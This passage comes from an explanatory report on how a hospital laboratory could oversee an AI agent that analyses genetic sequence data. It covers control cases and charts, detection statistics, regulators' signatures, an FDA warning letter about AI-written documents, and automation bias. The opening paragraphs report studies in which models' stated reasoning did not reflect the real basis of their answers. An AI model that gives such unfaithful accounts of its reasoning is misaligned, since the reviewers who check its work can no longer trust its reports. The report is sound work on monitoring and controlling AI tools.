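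Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, instead changed clinical details in the question, for example turning "acute" mountain sickness into "chronic". Across 11 openly available models, most of them small, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, which never mentioned the new detail. Two doctors who reviewed 197 of the edited questions thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the unchanged answers alone are not a serious problem. It is more worrying that the reasoning still described the original patient.

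A correct answer does not show that the explanation behind it is faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 medical questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did.

All this may apply less to System B, because a model can't analyse a sequence file first and write the reasoning afterwards, as it often can with a multiple-choice question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. The agent's account of a long calculation is therefore probably more trustworthy than its account of a single judgement, such as why it chose 20 reads. Human analysts also invent reasons after the fact, and their explanations have always been accepted under GLP.

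The laboratory can test a stated reason when it matters. If System B writes that it lowered the threshold because the DNA was degraded, a bioinformatician can rerun the case several times with a good-quality file and the same letter. If System B still lowers the threshold, the stated reason was false or incomplete.

### Control samples and control charts

Records help after someone has noticed a problem, but quality control is meant to reveal problems while the laboratory is still producing patients' results. The laboratory runs control samples, which have known results, alongside patients' samples. On each day of testing, CLIA by default requires two controls of different concentrations for a test that gives a number, and one positive and one negative control for a yes-or-no test. If the controls fail, the laboratory must not report the patients' results.

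Laboratories plot the results on a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The laboratory that measured lead in rice, for example, had an average of 200 micrograms per kilogram and a standard deviation of about 8, so it draws lines at 176 and 224, three standard deviations from the average. Chance alone would put a result outside the lines only about once in 370 measurements, so one such result is a good reason to stop. Ten results in a row above 200 are also suspicious, even if each is well inside the lines, because they suggest a small, lasting shift.

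System B either finds the variant in a control file or misses it, so a single control provides very little information about how often it misses variants. If it misses 10% of them, it still passes nine controls out of ten on average. The laboratory therefore has to count errors over many cases.

### A scheme of control cases for the gene panel

Suppose System B gets 2% of control cases wrong in normal operation, and a silent change at the supplier raises this to 10%. The laboratory runs *n* control cases a week and raises an alarm if at least *k* are wrong. The chance of an alarm is

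1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1,

where *p* is the error rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*.

At a normal error rate of 2%, 20 cases a week produce an average of 0.4 errors, with a standard deviation of 0.63. Shewhart's three-standard-deviation line is at 0.4 + 3 × 0.63 = 2.3, so three or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. The chance of a false alarm in a given week is 0.7%. If the error rate rises to 10%, the weekly chance of a true alarm is 32%.

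| Control cases a week | Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the rise in the first week | Within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 26% | 71% |
| 20 | 2 | 3.1 | 61% | 98% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.4 | 32% | 79% |
| 50 | 4 | 0.9 | 75% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 6 | 0.8 | 94% | Over 99% |

CLIA's two controls a day would total 10 a week, too few to detect the change reliably within a month. Detecting it within a week takes 50 to 100 cases, more than the 40 or so patients the hospital tests each week. At $5 an analysis, 100 cases a week would cost $26,000 a year.

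A cheaper scheme combines two rules, as control charts in chemistry do. The laboratory runs 20 cases a week and stops if three are wrong in any week, or if five of the 80 are wrong in any four-week period. The four-week rule has a 91% chance of detecting the rise in the first full four-week period after it begins, and the two rules together give about two false alarms every three years. The analyses cost $5,200 a year.

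The delay does limited harm at a single hospital, where about four patients a week have a harmful variant and the higher error rate causes roughly one extra miss every three weeks. Fifty hospitals with the same fault would have 50 times as many extra misses, but they could detect the fault much more easily if they agreed to pool their control results. With 20 control cases a week from each hospital, they would have 200 every working day, and errors would rise from about four a day to about 20.

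The control cases need some care in their design:

- At least half should be difficult, such as deletions or samples with few reads, because a fault that affects only deletions barely shows in a set of easy cases. The error rate on the chart is then not the patients' error rate, and the laboratory should use it only to detect changes.
- The laboratory should disguise the files, run them and clear the agent's notes about them just as it does with blind files.
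- The agent should have its current memory during the run, since a bad note is one of the faults the scheme is meant to catch.
- The laboratory should rotate cases through a pool of 100 or more. If it used the same 20 each week, the errors would not be independent and the figures in the table would no longer hold.

Counting positive reports from ordinary patients is a poor way to detect a rise in the miss rate, although it is free. If 200 patients a year have a harmful variant, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 10% would lower the number of true positives by 16, from 196 to 180. Chance alone changes such a count by about 14 from year to year.

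### After an alarm

When a control fails, CLIA requires the laboratory to evaluate patients' results back to the last acceptable run. This works in chemistry because a passing control is decent evidence that the instrument was working. For System B, a week with fewer than three errors is only weak evidence that the agent was working, because an agent that is wrong 10% of the time would still pass in 68% of weeks. The laboratory should instead look back to the last configuration change, which it can find only if it kept records. If it finds no recorded change, it may have to assume that the supplier changed something and rerun several months of files.

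Rerunning the failed case is a poor check, though staff may also be tempted to do it and carry on if the case passes. An agent whose outputs vary will often pass on the second attempt, whether or not it has a fault. It is better to run 60 further control cases the same day, for $300. Four or more errors would confirm the fault. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has an 86% chance of making that many errors, compared with only 3% for an agent that is working normally.

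### How hospitals monitor AI now

Hospitals offer few settled practices to copy for monitoring AI tools after release. Albert reports that Matthew Hanna's group at the University of Pittsburgh wrote its own monitoring procedures because no formal guidelines existed. The group runs a daily control on a tool that measures staining in tissue. Every month it checks that tool and others against their original output, and it aims to compare its models with known answers at least every six months. Hanna told Albert that the field had not yet determined how often to check or whether daily controls are the right approach.

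Hanna also distinguishes sudden failures from gradual ones. A new hospital records system can make a model fail on nearly every case, which pathologists notice immediately. A slightly different stain or patient population may shift the results gradually, which is much harder to notice. The rise from 2% to 10% is a gradual failure, and it is hard to notice because a geneticist would still find most reports correct.

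Money and staff are obstacles as well. The Mayo Clinic has more than 20 algorithms in clinical use in pathology and laboratory medicine, and a Duke University pathologist called the infrastructure for deploying and monitoring algorithms the current bottleneck, according to Albert. ADLM wants payment policies to account for the cost of overseeing AI. All of this is testimony about what hospitals do and doesn't measure how quickly their checks would catch a fault, so it gives little support to the FDA's idea of accepting less evidence before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards.

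Monitoring the software alone can also miss failures in how people use it. At Emory University, a model warned doctors about bleeding in the brain, but many of the alerts were for inpatients who had just had brain surgery and were expected to have some bleeding. Doctors largely ignored the model, and a control chart for it could still have shown no problems.

### What the signatures mean

Under CLIA, the laboratory director is responsible for the whole operation, including choosing and validating methods, quality control and staff competence. The director can delegate these tasks but remains responsible for them. GLP divides the job, and the study director is the "single point of study control", according to the FDA's *Organization & Personnel*, with overall responsibility for how staff conduct, analyse and report the study. Under the OECD's version of GLP, the study director signs the final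 report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data.

The quality assurance unit signs a much narrower statement. Its members inspect the work at intervals and check that the report matches the raw data, but they do not certify that the conclusion is right. Their statement lists the dates of their inspections. A second agent could help them compare a report with thousands of log entries, but GLP defines the unit as a person or part of an organisation, so a person still has to sign the statement.

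Study directors do not watch every step of a study. They accept the rats' recorded weights, for example, because trained people used calibrated scales and someone independent inspected the work. A director's signature means that they had good grounds for relying on work they did not see. A signature on an agent's work can mean the same only if the agent has a measured error rate, the controls work, someone inspects the records, and the signer has the authority and time to reject a result. Without these, the geneticist's signature on System B's report gives little assurance that the results are sound.

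On April 2, 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), states that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that it had not validated its manufacturing process before selling the products. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent, in the letter's words, "never told you it was required".

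The FDA cited the failure to review the documents as a violation, and said that if production resumed, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the agency cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts the letter as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

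The case is extreme. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and a careful laboratory would have little in common with this company. But the agent's error was an omission, and reading its documents might not have revealed it unless the reviewer already knew what they should contain. A geneticist reading a report that omits a *BRCA2* variant has the same difficulty. The letter requires review but does not specify what would make it effective.

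### Experts who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when they know enough to reject it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

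Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

Both experiments included far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. This might exaggerate the harm, but it could also understate the bias, because people probably check less carefully when a tool has been right for months. The radiologists also had the mammogram in front of them, while System B's reviewer would often have only the report.

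The pathologists in Galveston still read every slide, but they also use their prostate cancer algorithm to decide which cases to look at first. One of them told Albert that the tool had halved the time she spent sorting cases but not the time she spent diagnosing cancer. Trainees do not get their own access, so that they learn to recognise tumours without the algorithm's markings. This is a sensible way to keep reviewers able to disagree with the algorithm, though it loses much of the time an agent is supposed to save.

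### Reading, sampling or confirming

Suppose that in a year System B misses the variant in four of the 200 patients who have one, and reports a false variant in ten of the other 1,800. It then reports 206 patients as positive.

| Check | Work in a year | False variants caught | Missed variants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A geneticist reads all 2,000 reports | 500 hours, at 15 minutes each | Those that look implausible | Almost none |
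| A bioinformatician examines the full logs of 100 random patients | 300 hours, at three hours each | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 20 |
| A second laboratory method tests the 206 positive patients | 206 tests | Nearly all | None |
| System A analyses all 2,000 files as well | Little computing, plus time to resolve disagreements | Those that System A does not share | Those that System A finds |
| A second laboratory method tests all 2,000 patients | 2,000 tests | Nearly all | Nearly all |

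Regulators and professional bodies most often ask for a check in which every report is read, but this check is the weakest at catching missed variants. It improves if the geneticist also sees a ledger of removed variants, like BaseCamp's.

Sampling protects few individual patients. The 100 logs have a 19% chance of including any of the four missed variants. Sampling is much better at revealing recurring procedural errors. If the agent skips a step in 5% of cases, the sample is almost certain to include an example.

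A second laboratory method gives the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on the agent, or even on the same sequencing run. The hospital can afford it for patients reported as positive, who may be about to decide on surgery. If a test costs $100, testing the patients reported as negative as well would cost about $179,000 a year and find four missed variants, or roughly $45,000 for each one. Some hospitals might think that worth paying, but few test everyone now.

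Running System A on every file is the best value because it costs almost nothing and gives the geneticist a specific disagreement to resolve instead of a fluent report to approve. System A uses the same reads, so it cannot catch swapped tubes or a stretch of DNA that the machine never read. A hospital that does this may also find that System B adds little beyond the draft report.

The hospital can measure how well its human reviewers work. It could add two reports with planted errors to the geneticist's queue each week and intercept them before release. If the geneticist catches 60 out of 100 in a year, the hospital knows that its final check misses about 40% of errors of that kind, and it can stop relying on the geneticist's sign-off to catch them.
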